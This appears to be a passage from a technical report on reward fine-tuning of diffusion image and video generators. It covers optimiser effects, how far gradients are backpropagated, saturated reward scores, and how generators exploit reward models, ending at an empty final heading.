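The measurements of ε's effect come from training language models, not from reward fine-tuning. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), typical gradients shrank as models grew, to about the size of the default ε of 10⁻⁸. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of a model with 4.8 billion parameters. In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), values of ε from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁶ made little difference at the best learning rate, but 10⁻⁴ made the loss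 clearly worse because it suppressed the rescaling.

Whether a saturated reward shrinks the gradient to the size of ε depends on how large the gradient was to begin with and on the value of ε, a software default that few people look at. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on a family of language models, notes that PyTorch sets ε to 10⁻⁸ while some popular training code sets it to 10⁻⁵. If a weight's gradient would be 10⁻⁶ with a head slope of 1, it falls to 10⁻⁹ at p = 0.999. The step is then 9% of normal with the PyTorch default and 0.01% with the larger ε. The hyperparameter table of Clark and colleagues doesn't list ε. Published runs would need to report both ε and the typical gradient per weight before anyone could rule out that ε shrank their steps.

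### When something else sets the direction

Adam rescales the sum of all the gradients that reach a weight. If a reward saturates and its part of the sum shrinks, the weights keep moving just as fast, but the other gradients determine the direction.

A penalty for leaving the original model is one such part. Clark and colleagues tried a version that penalises the squared difference between the noise estimates of the fine-tuned and original models. The penalty's gradient grows as the models move apart, and training settles where it balances the reward gradient. When the reward saturates, its gradient shrinks and the balance point moves back towards the original model. This returns the images to where the reward still has a slope, so the run should settle near the edge of the flat region. Training would look stable there, but a lower penalty weight would change where it settles.

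In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a penalty that can keep changing a model even without a reward. Their method doesn't use the reward's slope, but its loss also has two parts, a reward term and a penalty. The penalty ties the model to a version of the original that samples with classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence. They point out that without a reward signal, training teaches the model to imitate guided sampling. The images could then change visibly, and perhaps improve, without any contribution from the reward. They also vary the penalty's strength with the reward to allow fast learning early on and limit exploitation later, which is another way to deliberately make the reward curve level off.

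#### Mixtures of rewards

A saturated reward is harder to notice when it is one of several. For their largest model, Clark and colleagues maximised a weighted sum of three rewards, with weights of 10 on PickScore, 2 on HPSv2 and 0.05 on the LAION aesthetic score. The weights differ so much because the rewards' gradients have very different sizes. Clark and colleagues tried a few settings and chose by the quality of the samples, so the weights balanced the gradients only roughly. Exact balance would mean that the aesthetic gradient was 200 times as large as PickScore's before weighting.

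Fixed weights can't maintain such a balance if one reward goes flat. Suppose three rewards contribute gradients of equal size at right angles to each other, and one shrinks to a hundredth of its size. The combined gradient gets only 18% shorter, and Adam compensates for that too, so neither the total gradient nor the update size would look alarming in a log. The weighted sum of rewards would also keep rising because the other two would still be improving.

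Plotting each reward separately helps less than one might expect, because these scores tend to rise together. Clark and colleagues used DRaFT-1 to train one model on PickScore alone, and its HPSv2 score rose from 0.2695 to 0.2875. A model trained on HPSv2 itself reached 0.3467, so the PickScore model made almost a quarter of that gain without any gradient from HPSv2. In a mixture, a reward's score could therefore keep rising after that reward had stopped contributing gradient. None of the three rewards showed signs of saturating in the actual run, and HPSv2's head was far from flat. The risk is greater if a yes-probability is added to a mixture like this one.

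#### A few images in the batch

With a single reward, Adam partly compensates when unsaturated images become rare. Suppose only one training step in 100 includes an unsaturated image, and the other steps have zero gradient. The average gradient is then a hundredth of what it would be if every step included one, but √v, which Adam divides by, falls to a tenth. The average step is therefore a tenth of full size instead of a hundredth. Training continues more slowly, and the model learns only from the prompts that still produce unsaturated images.

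After a long flat stretch, one such image can have an unusually large effect. Kingma and Ba show that when all earlier gradients were zero, the step can be (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) times the learning rate, or about 3.2 times at the default settings. Momentum then keeps moving the weight, for a total distance of about 32 full-size steps. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, traced sudden jumps in training loss to a related problem, in which v keeps decaying after the gradients have started growing again, making the steps too large. They observed this in ordinary network training, but if it also happens in reward fine-tuning, a plateau caused by saturation could end in an abrupt jump.

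### Policy gradients and nearly equal scores

Group-based policy-gradient methods such as Flow-GRPO have their own way of rescaling. For each prompt they generate a group of images and turn each reward Rᵢ into an advantage,

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

which decides how strongly to reinforce that image. The division has no memory, so it adjusts to a sudden saturation at once, where Adam needs thousands of steps.

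Dividing by a group's standard deviation enlarges errors along with real differences. If two groups of images have log-odds centered around 2 and 7, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, their yes-probabilities have standard deviations of about 0.05 and 0.0005. After the division, both groups carry equal weight. A random error of 0.0005 in each score hardly matters in the first group, but in the second it is as large as the differences between the images.

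In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) blame reward hacking on this effect, which they call "illusory advantage". They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO on groups of eight images. With HPSv2 as the reward, the score kept rising, but around step 160 image quality collapsed and colours became garish. With UnifiedReward, a reward model built on a VLM, images darkened unnaturally, but more slowly. HPSv2 scores cluster more tightly within a group than UnifiedReward scores, which fits their explanation. Trivial score differences near a plateau may therefore push a policy-gradient run into exploiting the reward, whereas a direct run would slow down.

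The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for reward hacking. The gradient contains a factor of one over the standard deviation, but an optimiser like Adam cancels any part of it that all groups share. The factor still makes groups with trivial differences count as much as groups with real ones.

A control experiment by Wang and colleagues raises a further doubt. They kept UnifiedReward but replaced each image's score with the share of the other images in its group that it outscored. This reduced the darkening and raised the result on their test of prompt-following from 63.62 to 64.32. But ranking eight different scores always spreads them evenly from 0 to 1, even if they differ only in the sixth decimal place. Ranking therefore magnifies trivial gaps too, so the improvement probably has another source, such as ignoring how far ahead the top image is. In addition, the scores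 in their study were close together because the images were similar, not because the head was saturated.

When the scores in a group are identical, there are no differences to magnify. *PromptEcho* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared two rewards from the same 32-billion-parameter VLM, each used to train the generator Z-Image. One was a score that the VLM wrote out. The other, also called PromptEcho, was the average log-probability that the VLM assigned to the words of the prompt after seeing the image. A judge model compared images from each trained generator with images from Z-Image before this training. The generator trained with PromptEcho won 61.5% of the comparisons and lost 34.7%. The one trained with written scores did not improve, winning 28.0%, losing 31.3% and tying the rest.

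They attribute the gap mainly to the VLM often writing the same score for every image of a prompt, even though some images followed the prompt better than others. They don't report in the main text how often this happened, and written scores also suffer from random variation and hallucination, so ties may not explain the whole gap. Their training subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, but a tied group gives no signal with or without that division. Rounding high yes-probabilities to bfloat16 can create the same ties in a continuous reward.

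## What stalls a run when the score is not flat?

A run can stall because the gradient deteriorates as it passes back through the sampling steps, even when the reward model responds well to small changes. The clearest evidence comes from Clark and colleagues, who in 2023 fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 against HPSv2 several times, varying the number of sampling steps that the gradient passed through. The final scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.35. HPSv2's head is steep over that whole range, so the low scores are due to the optimiser, not the reward model. Other researchers have since found a reward that barely improves with training on late steps, and have developed shorter routes for the gradient. Worked examples without a named source are this report's own calculations.

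### What the sampling steps do to a gradient

A simple sampler updates the latent by

xₜ₋₁ = xₜ − (1/T) · u(xₜ),

where T is the number of steps and u is a velocity that the denoising network supplies. Dou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Look One Step*, start from this form to write out the gradient of a whole sampling run. On the way back, each step multiplies the gradient by the Jacobian

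∂xₜ₋₁/∂xₜ = I − (1/T) · ∂u/∂xₜ.

The identity matrix I passes the gradient on unchanged, and the network's derivative, ∂u/∂xₜ, distorts it. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026) gives the same formula, with uneven step sizes, for flow-matching models. These models, which include FLUX, are closely related to diffusion models, and their networks predict the velocity directly.

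Using fewer steps hardly limits the compounding, because each step then covers more of the path. If u falls by 5 for every unit change in the latent along some direction, the gradient along that direction grows 107-fold over 50 steps and still about 80-fold over 25.

A gradient can vanish and explode at the same time. If half of it lies in directions that grow 107-fold and half in shrinking ones, it ends up about 75 times as long as it started, and practically all of that length comes from the growing half. The information in the other half is lost, although a log of the gradient's size would show only growth. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026) lists both vanishing and exploding gradients as risks. Three groups have measured the gradient at different depths in image generators, and all three found growth: Clark and colleagues, Dou and colleagues, and Wu,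 Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. (This is a different group from the Wu, Gao and colleagues who built RewardDance.)

Backpropagating through a long sampling chain can also make the gradient mostly noise. Suppose the reward depends on a single weight θ as r = θ + 0.01 · sin(1000θ). The curve rises steadily, with ripples too small to see on a plot. But its slope is 1 + 10 · cos(1000θ), which swings between −9 and 11 and has the wrong sign at 47% of values of θ. Even averaging the slope at 16 random values of θ would give the wrong sign about 29% of the time. A long sampling run can produce similar ripples because it magnifies tiny changes. The gradient through all 50 steps can therefore be less useful for training than the gradient through the last step alone, even though the full gradient is the exact slope of the reward and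 the last-step gradient omits 49 of its 50 terms.

### Truncation depth and the final score

Clark and colleagues varied the truncation depth K while keeping the reward, prompts and learning rate the same. Each run lasted 10,000 training steps, with 16 images per step. DRaFT-LV backpropagates through only the last denoising step, but uses extra re-noised copies of each image.

| Training | Final HPSv2 score | Gain | Share of DRaFT-LV's gain |
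|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 0.2695 | | |
| K = 50 | 0.3033 | 0.0338 | 40% |
| K = 30 | 0.3116 | 0.0421 | 50% |
| K = 10 | 0.3431 | 0.0736 | 88% |
| K = 5 | 0.3500 | 0.0805 | 96% |
| K = 1 | 0.3467 | 0.0772 | 92% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.3536 | 0.0841 | 100% |

The run with K = 50 had the lowest final score, 0.3033, even though its updates took the most computation. It wouldn't have looked like a failure, because the best generator in the comparison without reward fine-tuning scored only 0.2786. Someone who had only this run would have put HPSv2's ceiling near 0.30, but other runs reached 0.35. The table gives only final scores, so the K = 50 run may still have been climbing slowly when it ended, with its learning rate reduced to a tenth.

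A little depth seems to help. K = 5 beat K = 1 on all four kinds of test prompt (animation, concept art, painting and photo), though by small margins and without error bars. When Clark and colleagues used the LAION aesthetic score as the reward, results got worse as K rose above 10. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) studies a related method, adjoint matching, which works out how the reward depends on each intermediate latent and trains the steps to follow that signal. Rewards improved as training covered more of the final steps, but the gains levelled off after about 10 to 15. The researchers concluded that most of the useful signal lies near the end of sampling.

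Clark and colleagues also examined the gradients, which grew with K and, for K above 30, were nearly perpendicular to the gradient for K = 1. The growth alone could explain the angle. The K = 1 gradient comes from the last step and is one term in the sum for larger K. If the terms from earlier steps add up to a vector ten times as long in an unrelated direction, the full sum lies 84 degrees from the K = 1 gradient.

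Training through a single step works so well partly because all the sampling steps share the same LoRA weights. Clark and colleagues tested this by taking models trained through the last few steps and switching the LoRA weights on for only part of the sampling run. The images changed substantially only when the weights were active for at least 10 to 20 steps, so training on the last few steps had usefully changed the earlier ones too.

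Clark and colleagues trained a second network, called a critic, to predict the final reward from an intermediate latent. Each sampling step took its gradient from the critic, so the method could train early steps without a long chain of Jacobians. On HPSv2 it did better than backpropagation through all 50 steps but worse than the truncated versions, partly because the critic's predictions were poor for early steps. This suggests that the long chain harms training, and that training early steps is not harmful in itself.

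### Why clipping helps long chains

Clark and colleagues clipped the gradient in all their experiments. With PickScore as the reward, they compared seven limits on the gradient's norm, from 0.001 to 1,000. With K = 50, the tightest limit improved training substantially and the loosest hindered it. With K = 1, the limit made almost no difference. Clipping narrowed the gap between long and short chains but did not close it.

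Adam already cancels any constant difference in gradient size, so clipping probably helps by reducing variation between updates. Suppose a weight's gradient normally has size 1, and a single batch produces a gradient of 1,000. The outlier moves the weight about as far as 32 ordinary steps would, in that batch's direction. It also raises Adam's running average of squared gradients from 1 to about 1,000, which cuts the following steps to 3% of their normal size. They are still at 5% after 1,000 steps and at 36% after 5,000. One bad batch could therefore flatten the reward curve for much of a 10,000-step run, and a bad batch every thousand steps would prevent the run from recovering.

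A tight clipping limit prevents this. If every gradient exceeds the limit, clipping gives them all the same length, so the outlier has no more influence than any other batch. With K = 1, the gradients are probably similar in length already, so clipping only rescales them, and Adam cancels the rescaling.

### AlignProp's opposite result

In the same year, Prabhudesai and colleagues reported nearly the reverse. They also trained against HPSv2, and they quote its scores multiplied by ten. The original model scored 2.74 on the training prompts. After 100 epochs, the average reward was 2.91 with K = 1, 3.14 with K = 10 and 3.30 with AlignProp's random K between 0 and 50. They concluded that sending the gradient through only a few steps underfits the reward. Within two epochs of full backpropagation, however, the model was generating the same image for every prompt, so they made K random to prevent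 this collapse.

Random truncation also turns down the early steps. A step contributes to an update only when K is large enough to reach it. With K spread evenly from 0 to 50, the last sampling step contributes to 98% of updates, a step in the middle to about half and the very first step to 2%. AlignProp therefore gives the least weight, on average, to the terms that have passed through the most Jacobians. (Removing the bias of truncation altogether would require enlarging the rarely included terms to compensate, and the AlignProp formula doesn't do so.)

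The two papers contradict each other less than they seem to. AlignProp's best score, 3.30, corresponds to 0.330 on the original scale, and Clark and colleagues reached 0.3467 with K = 1. The generators and prompts differed slightly, but K = 1 can evidently score higher than it did in the AlignProp experiment. That run may have been too short or used unsuitable settings.

The learning rate is an obvious possible cause. Prabhudesai and colleagues used 0.001, five times the 0.0002 of Clark and colleagues' large runs, so Adam would have taken steps about five times as large. They also don't mention gradient clipping. Large steps along an exploding gradient could ruin a generator within two epochs, whereas smaller, clipped steps let Clark and colleagues' K = 50 run improve slowly. A high learning rate can also hurt short chains. When Dou and colleagues ran K = 1 at 0.0004, training became unstable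 after a while.

It is also unclear whether full backpropagation failed for the same reason in both studies. Prabhudesai and colleagues describe the collapse as over-optimisation, which implies a high reward, while Clark and colleagues' run with K = 50 ended with a low one. The AlignProp ablation table leaves out the full-backpropagation run, and without its reward, one can't tell whether the model had over-optimised HPSv2 or a few huge updates had disrupted its training.

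Wu, Hao and colleagues later compared the methods, giving each the same settings and two hours on four GPUs. AlignProp came last on all seven rewards. The result is inconclusive because AlignProp's updates take longer, so it completed fewer of them, and the shared learning rate of 0.00002 was one-fiftieth of the rate its inventors chose.

In one of the seven tasks, removing books from pictures, the detector's score for books averaged 0.93 after training with AlignProp, 0.10 after DRaFT-LV and below 0.01 after every other method. Prabhudesai and colleagues had removed books successfully with AlignProp at their own settings. All the methods used the same detector, so flat regions in its score can't by themselves explain why the AlignProp run stalled. No published experiment seems to vary K, the learning rate and the clipping limit together, which would be necessary to separate their effects.

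### A reward that depends on early steps

Another of the seven rewards was symmetry, which needs no trained reward model. The formula is

‖I − flip(I)‖₁ / std(I),

where flip(I) is the mirror image of the picture I, the numerator adds up the differences between their pixels, and std(I) is the spread of the pixel values. Dividing by the spread discourages pictures of a single colour. Training minimises this number, along with a CLIP term that keeps the picture faithful to its prompt. Wu, Hao and colleagues' own method, DRTune, brought it down to 0.055. Two versions of ReFL, two of DRaFT and AlignProp all ended between 0.725 and 0.784.

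These results clearly fall short of the best possible score of 0, which any picture joined to its own mirror image achieves. Wu, Hao and colleagues attribute the failures to the order in which a diffusion model works. Early steps settle the overall layout, on which symmetry depends, and late steps fill in detail. Prabhudesai and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they switched off the LoRA weights for parts of the sampling run. ReFL and DRaFT with a small K backpropagate through late steps only, when the layout is largely fixed. AlignProp does train early steps, so its failure needs another explanation, such as exploding gradients or the small number of updates it completed.

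Preference scores depend much less on early steps. On HPS v2.1, DRTune reached 40.63 and the better version of ReFL reached 39.43. On PickScore, the two were nearly equal, at 0.2492 and 0.2491. A training method can therefore nearly match the best known result on one reward and barely improve another.

### Shorter routes for the gradient

DRTune reaches the early steps by blocking part of the gradient. In each sampling step, the old latent affects the new one in two ways. The sampler carries a scaled copy of it over, and the network bases its noise estimate on it. DRTune treats the network's input as a constant:

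xₜ₋₁ = aₜ · xₜ + bₜ · ε(stop(xₜ)),

where aₜ and bₜ are numbers set by the sampler, ε is the network's noise estimate and "stop" means that no gradient passes. (Some samplers also add fresh noise at this point.) The gradient returns only through the scaled copy, so each step multiplies it by a known number instead of a Jacobian. DRTune also saves computation by training only a few evenly spaced steps in each update.

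Wu, Hao and colleagues tested this block separately by adding it to the older methods. The gradient's size had risen rapidly once K reached about 15, and the block removed most of this growth. DRaFT through all the steps improved its reward only with the block. AlignProp reached a similar reward in about half as many updates when the block was added. Each pair of runs used the same reward model, so the difference came from the backward path alone.

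The blocked gradient leaves out how a change in an early latent alters the network's later estimates. *LeapAlign* (2026) calls this missing part the "nested gradient" and treats it as useful information. The method keeps it but multiplies it by an adjustable factor α to limit its size.

Dou and colleagues developed a shortcut similar to DRTune's. At each update, they pick one sampling step at random, compute how the weights affect the network's output at that step, and combine this with the reward's gradient at the final image, skipping every Jacobian in between. With ordinary backpropagation, the gradient grew sharply as it passed through more steps, but with the shortcut its size stayed stable. Over 1,000 training steps on aesthetic scores and HPSv2, the shortcut learned faster than AlignProp with random K and took about half the time.

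Dou and colleagues also prove that the shortcut stays close to the exact gradient, but the proof relies on an assumption that fits their measurements poorly. They write the sampling run as a single update that recomputes all the latents together, and assume that this update shrinks differences by a factor λ below 1. The shortcut's error is then at most λ/(1 − λ) times a fixed constant. The same assumption limits the exact gradient to 1/(1 − λ) times that constant, so the exact gradient can explode only if λ is very close to 1. The guarantee is then weak, since at λ = 0.99 it allows an error of 99 times the constant. In the runs where the shortcut helps most, it probably helps because it differs from the exact gradient.

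Another of their experiments shows how a poor gradient can make a network look robust. They kept the generator's weights fixed and searched for small changes to the starting noise that would make an image classifier, ResNet-50, mislabel the picture. They tested 1,179 pictures, with 30 updates each and a fixed limit on the size of the change. Attacks using AdjointDPM and DOODL, two methods that backpropagate through the entire sampling run, succeeded 52.5% and 51.6% of the time. Attacks using the shortcut succeeded 96.3% of the time. A tester with only the older methods would have concluded that the classifier withstood almost half of the attacks. The search used plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, so part of the gap could come from a rate that suited the shortcut better.

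Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, give two reasons why earlier methods avoid early steps. Gradients explode on the way back, and heavy noise corrupts the reward's gradient. ReFL's one-step prediction, for example, is poor when the latent is still mostly noise. Their method, Direct-Align, starts from a finished picture x₀ and adds noise that it keeps a record of:

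xₜ = αₜ · x₀ + σₜ · ε.

Anyone who knows ε can solve this for x₀ exactly. Direct-Align has the model estimate a small part of the noise and removes the rest using the recorded ε, so the reward model receives a much clearer image. Even when the latent is 95% noise, the recovered image shows the rough structure of the original. Shen and colleagues demonstrate this with sample images but don't measure how noisy the gradients are.

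Access to early steps did not raise the trained score any further. On FLUX.1-dev, the average HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.289 to 0.294 with Direct-Align, compared with 0.296 for DRaFT-LV and 0.298 for ReFL. But annotators flagged markedly more reward hacking when Shen and colleagues trained Direct-Align against PickScore on only the last quarter of the noise levels than when they trained it on the first quarter. Late-step training avoids the long chain, but it has the most influence on texture and colour, where these reward models have known biases.

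Sampling shortcuts can also stall training. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* examines methods that replace a long stretch of sampling with a single jump to compute gradients. The jump only approximates the image the sampler would produce, and the error grows with the length of the jump. When the error is large, the gradient's direction becomes unreliable and training becomes unstable.

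### When other gradients outweigh the reward

Some generators need only a few sampling steps, which removes most of the chain. Developers usually make them by distillation, which trains a fast model to reproduce a slow one's results. In *Rewards Are Enough for Fast Photo-Realistic Text-to-image Generation*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2025) re-implemented Diff-Instruct++, which combines a distillation loss with a reward, and plotted the size of both gradients during training. Few papers track a reward's gradient over a whole run. In this one, the reward never became flat enough for its gradient to fall below that of the distillation loss. The result is weak evidence about 50-step sampling, where the chain could have changed both the size and the direction of the gradient.

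When Luo and colleagues trained on several rewards at once with fixed weights, the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, stalled before reaching a high value. They then divided each reward's gradient with respect to the picture by the gradient's length, so that no reward could dominate merely because its gradient was larger, and the CLIP score rose along with the others. The CLIP score had a usable gradient all along, but the fixed weights had given it too little influence over the updates.

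## Do exploitation and stalling occur in the same runs?

Exploitation and stalling can occur in the same run, and in the clearest case exploitation was well under way before the reward curve flattened. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 with ReFL until its score levelled off. The model ended with the highest ImageReward score of the five methods compared, but its pictures had filled with fine, noisy detail, and human raters placed it fourth. A ceiling on the reward doesn't reliably prevent exploitation, because most of it can happen while the score is still below the ceiling.

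### From exploit to plateau

Suppose the reward is a yes-probability, and the raw score is s = q + 4a. Here q is real improvement in the picture, and a is the strength of some artefact, such as fine noise, that raises the score without improving anything. Plain gradient ascent changes each quantity in proportion to its slope, so a grows four times as fast as q. Each unit of a also counts four times as much, so the artefact supplies 16/17, or 94%, of the rise in the score. (If Adam moved q and a at equal speed, the share would be 80%.)

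A run that starts at p = 0.5 reaches p = 0.99 once s has risen by 4.6. By then the slope of the head has dropped from 0.25 to about 0.01, and the reward curve levels off. The flat region therefore ends the exploit only after the artefact is in the pictures and the reward has made 98% of its possible gain over the starting value.

A run can also stall after exploiting the reward even if the reward model's head hasn't saturated. The training objective is an average of scores with no term for variety, so it is highest when every starting noise leads to the highest-scoring image for its prompt. If the reward model doesn't use the prompt, as with the LAION aesthetic predictor, a single image can score highest for every prompt. Once the generator produces only that image, and no small change to it raises the score, the gradient is zero regardless of the head's slope. The reward curve is then flat,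 as it is when the head saturates.

### Scores that rose while pictures got worse

Zhang and colleagues trained on 1.5 million prompts from real users. They compared ReFL and DRaFT-LV with their own policy-gradient method and with two methods that give more weight to high-scoring samples. One of those two, RAFT, diverged. In the other runs that trained on fresh samples, the average reward rose steadily and then levelled off, which Zhang and colleagues treated as convergence.

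| Method | ImageReward score | LAION aesthetic score | Rank with human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 2) | 0.170 | 5.783 | |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| Policy gradient | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| Reward-weighted training | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| RAFT | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |

If training continues until the score stops rising, the comparison almost certainly takes place after any exploit has fully developed. An earlier ReFL checkpoint might have ranked higher. Zhang and colleagues show the noise in images from several stages of ReFL training and link it to the rapid rise in ImageReward. The aesthetic score, which ReFL had not trained on, was little help in detecting the problem, since it ended slightly above the original model's.

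It isn't clear what flattened the ReFL curve. ImageReward's linear head can't have caused it. The reward-to-loss map could have, because Zhang and colleagues list it as a ReLU. ReFL's second loss, which is computed on ordinary images, could also have caused it. Their paper reports no gradient measurements that would identify the cause.

DRaFT-LV levelled off much lower, at 0.818. This was not the highest reward possible, because ReFL reached 1.290 on the same model and prompts. DRaFT-LV used smaller batches and a different learning rate, and either could have limited its score. Human raters ranked its images above ReFL's despite the lower score.

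Zhang and colleagues suspect that direct methods are more prone to reward hacking because they have access to the reward model's gradients. But their own method also produced grainy, less realistic pictures when they left out the extra training on ordinary images. Even with that training, the skin tones of people in the pictures became less varied, going from 0.567 to 0.659 on a measure where 0 means an even spread over four categories.

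In their aesthetic runs, Clark and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. The methods they compared first improved the pictures, then collapsed to very similar, high-scoring ones. They describe the pictures but not the shape of the reward curve at the moment of collapse, so it is less certain here than in the ReFL run whether the collapse or the plateau came first.

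One of the two remedies they tried was dropout in the aesthetic predictor, which switches off a random share of its units each time it scores a picture. The collapse still happened with 95% of the units off. A possible reason is that, if their predictor was linear like the version in IQA-PyTorch, dropout with the usual rescaling leaves its average gradient unchanged. Each step gets noisier, but over many steps the training still pushes in the same direction.

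The other remedy was a bonus for differences between images in the same batch. A large bonus, based on a learned measure of visual similarity, made the images more varied. But it also lowered the aesthetic score and made the images overly stylised, so the model had exploited the bonus as well.

Two smaller experiments had similar results. When Clark and colleagues trained on the CLIP score for the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", the score improved, but image quality declined after many steps. When they rewarded images for being hard to compress as JPEG files, over-trained models covered the images in fine texture and depicted the subjects less faithfully, in one case giving an octopus more than eight arms.

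### A reward with a ceiling

*Diffusion-DRF* compares several rewards, which allows a closer look at whether a ceiling helps. It uses each reward in a separate run to fine-tune Wan2.1, a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. Each model was tested throughout training on VBench-2.0, whose overall score combines creativity, common sense, controllability, human fidelity and physics. The paper reports the best checkpoint from each run.

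| Reward | Best overall score | Diversity score | Course of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Wan2.1) | 52.99 | 58.6 | |
| PickScore | 49.62 | 29.5 | Deteriorated early and fell far below the original model |
| VideoAlign, a learned video reward | 53.55 | 52.4 | Improved, then gradually declined |
| Vanilla-DRF, one yes-or-no question | 53.70 | Not given | Improved, then became unstable |
| Diffusion-DRF, many questions with explanations | 55.38 | 64.4 | Stayed above the original model, but collapsed after about 3,000 steps |

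Training with PickScore hurt the model almost from the start, and even the best checkpoint scored 3.37 points below the original model. The whole drop came from creativity, which fell from 53.79 to 35.97, while human fidelity and physics rose. The drop in creativity and the halved diversity score suggest that the model had settled on a narrow style. In single-prompt tests of 100 training steps, the researchers also saw clear style shifts or distortions with PickScore and VideoAlign.

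Vanilla-DRF and the full method both use the log-probability of fixed answers as the reward, so the reward can't exceed zero. At its best checkpoint, Vanilla-DRF scored 0.71 points higher overall than the original model. Its physics score had risen by 7.2 points, but its scores for creativity, common sense and human fidelity had all fallen. Its performance later declined despite the limit on the reward. Like the yes-probability in the toy example, log p flattens only when the reward is close to its maximum.

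The full method lasted longer, with its best checkpoint at step 1,500, compared with step 500 for VideoAlign. Sixteen annotators compared videos from the fine-tuned and original models for 200 prompts, judging only how well they matched the text. They preferred the fine-tuned model 29% of the time and the original 17%, with ties in the rest. The fine-tuned model also collapsed after about 3,000 steps. A version trained on longer, step-by-step explanations collapsed sooner. Its overall score dropped from 54.85 at 2,000 steps to 51.89 at 3,000, and its creativity score dropped from 53.75 to 43.75.

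The training curves in *Diffusion-DRF* show the benchmark score but not the reward. If the reward stayed high while the benchmark score fell, the model was exploiting the reward. If both fell together, the optimiser had probably become unstable. The researchers favour exploitation, and the patterns in their shorter experiments support that explanation, but those experiments can't show what happened after step 3,000.

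In one set of experiments they used a single type of question at a time:

- Questions about physics raised the physics score from 48.40 to 56.28 but cut creativity from 53.79 to 37.04.
- Questions about the match with the prompt raised controllability slightly and lowered human fidelity from 80.65 to 74.88.
- Questions about visual quality kept human fidelity almost level, but creativity and common sense fell.

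All three models ended with lower overall scores than the original. Scores rose in areas the questions covered and fell in others. This pattern fits exploitation better than a breakdown of the optimiser, which would be more likely to lower scores in every area.

The fine-tuned generator also scored higher when the vision-language model (VLM) received more of each clip's 49 frames. With only two frames, the generator scored 50.83, which is worse than no fine-tuning. Its score rose to 51.45 with four frames, 52.19 with six, 54.80 with eight and 55.38 with ten. The reward had the same ceiling each time. With two frames, the generator could raise the reward without getting the other 47 right.

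The researchers also added blur, noise or frozen frames to part of a clip and measured how much of the gradient fell on the damaged part. A value of 1 means that the part's share of the gradient matched its share of the video. Questions about the prompt gave 2.34 for damage to objects that the caption mentioned, but 1.05 for damage to a background that it didn't mention. A generator trained on those questions alone would get almost no signal to repair an unmentioned background, even if the reward was far from its ceiling. The full set of questions gave 2.23 for damage to unmentioned backgrounds.

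A further experiment varied the information in the reward. For questions about physics and visual quality, the VLM normally compares the generated video with a real one that has the same caption. The generator scored 53.02 with yes-or-no answers alone and no real video, 53.15 with explanations added, 53.30 with the real video added instead, and 55.38 with both. Repeated runs of the full method varied by about 0.26, so neither addition made a clear difference alone. All four rewards have a ceiling at zero, so the ceiling can't explain the gain.

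The optimiser had a comparable effect. Backpropagating through only the last sampling step gave the full method a best score of 53.16, compared with 55.38 for the last four. A weak benchmark result therefore doesn't by itself point to a flaw in the reward.

### Collapse on a steep score

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) call the loss of variety "preference mode collapse" and measure it separately from picture quality in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. Their benchmark has 3,200 prompts that ask for particular faces, art styles, layouts and lighting. A collapsed model produces similar pictures whatever the prompt specifies.

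Training FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO on HPS-v2.1, a version of HPSv2, raised the score from 0.310 to 0.367. Coverage of art styles fell from 0.179 to 0.044, and a measure of variation in colour and brightness fell from 0.408 to 0.168. Training with DanceGRPO had similar but milder effects. At a cosine of 0.367 the head still has about 93% of its maximum slope, so diversity collapsed where the score curve was far from flat.

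Both of these are policy-gradient methods, while two direct methods in the same comparison mostly kept their variety. This seems to count against the suspicion that direct methods are more prone to reward hacking. But the direct methods trained for 20 steps and the policy-gradient methods for 300, so the length of training may matter more than the type of gradient.

Chen and colleagues' own method, D²-Align, is one of the direct methods. They noticed that HPS-v2.1 gives high scores to glossy pictures, and that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowers the score of such a picture. D²-Align looks for a similar correction automatically by freezing the generator and learning a vector b that shifts the text embedding e. Apart from some rescaling, the corrected embedding is e + 2b. The generator then trains on the cosine between its picture's embedding and the corrected text embedding. Because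 b is fitted to give high scores to the original generator's pictures, it may also partly pull the generator towards what those pictures have in common.

The resulting model reached 0.343 on the uncorrected score. Its style coverage (0.253) and its colour and brightness variation (0.412) were both higher than the original model's. In a blind comparison of five models, 20 evaluators chose its pictures as the best overall 48.2% of the time.

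Combining rewards can change the direction of the reward signal, because two rewards with different weaknesses have gradients that point in different directions. In the toy example, adding a second score of q − 4a would cancel the artefact completely. Chen and colleagues argue that combining rewards, like penalising departures from the original model, changes only the size of the signal. Their own results suggest otherwise for combined rewards. When they added a CLIP score to HPS-v2.1, Flow-GRPO recovered roughly two-thirds of the variety it had lost in style, layout and tone.

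### Would a cap stop the exploit in time?

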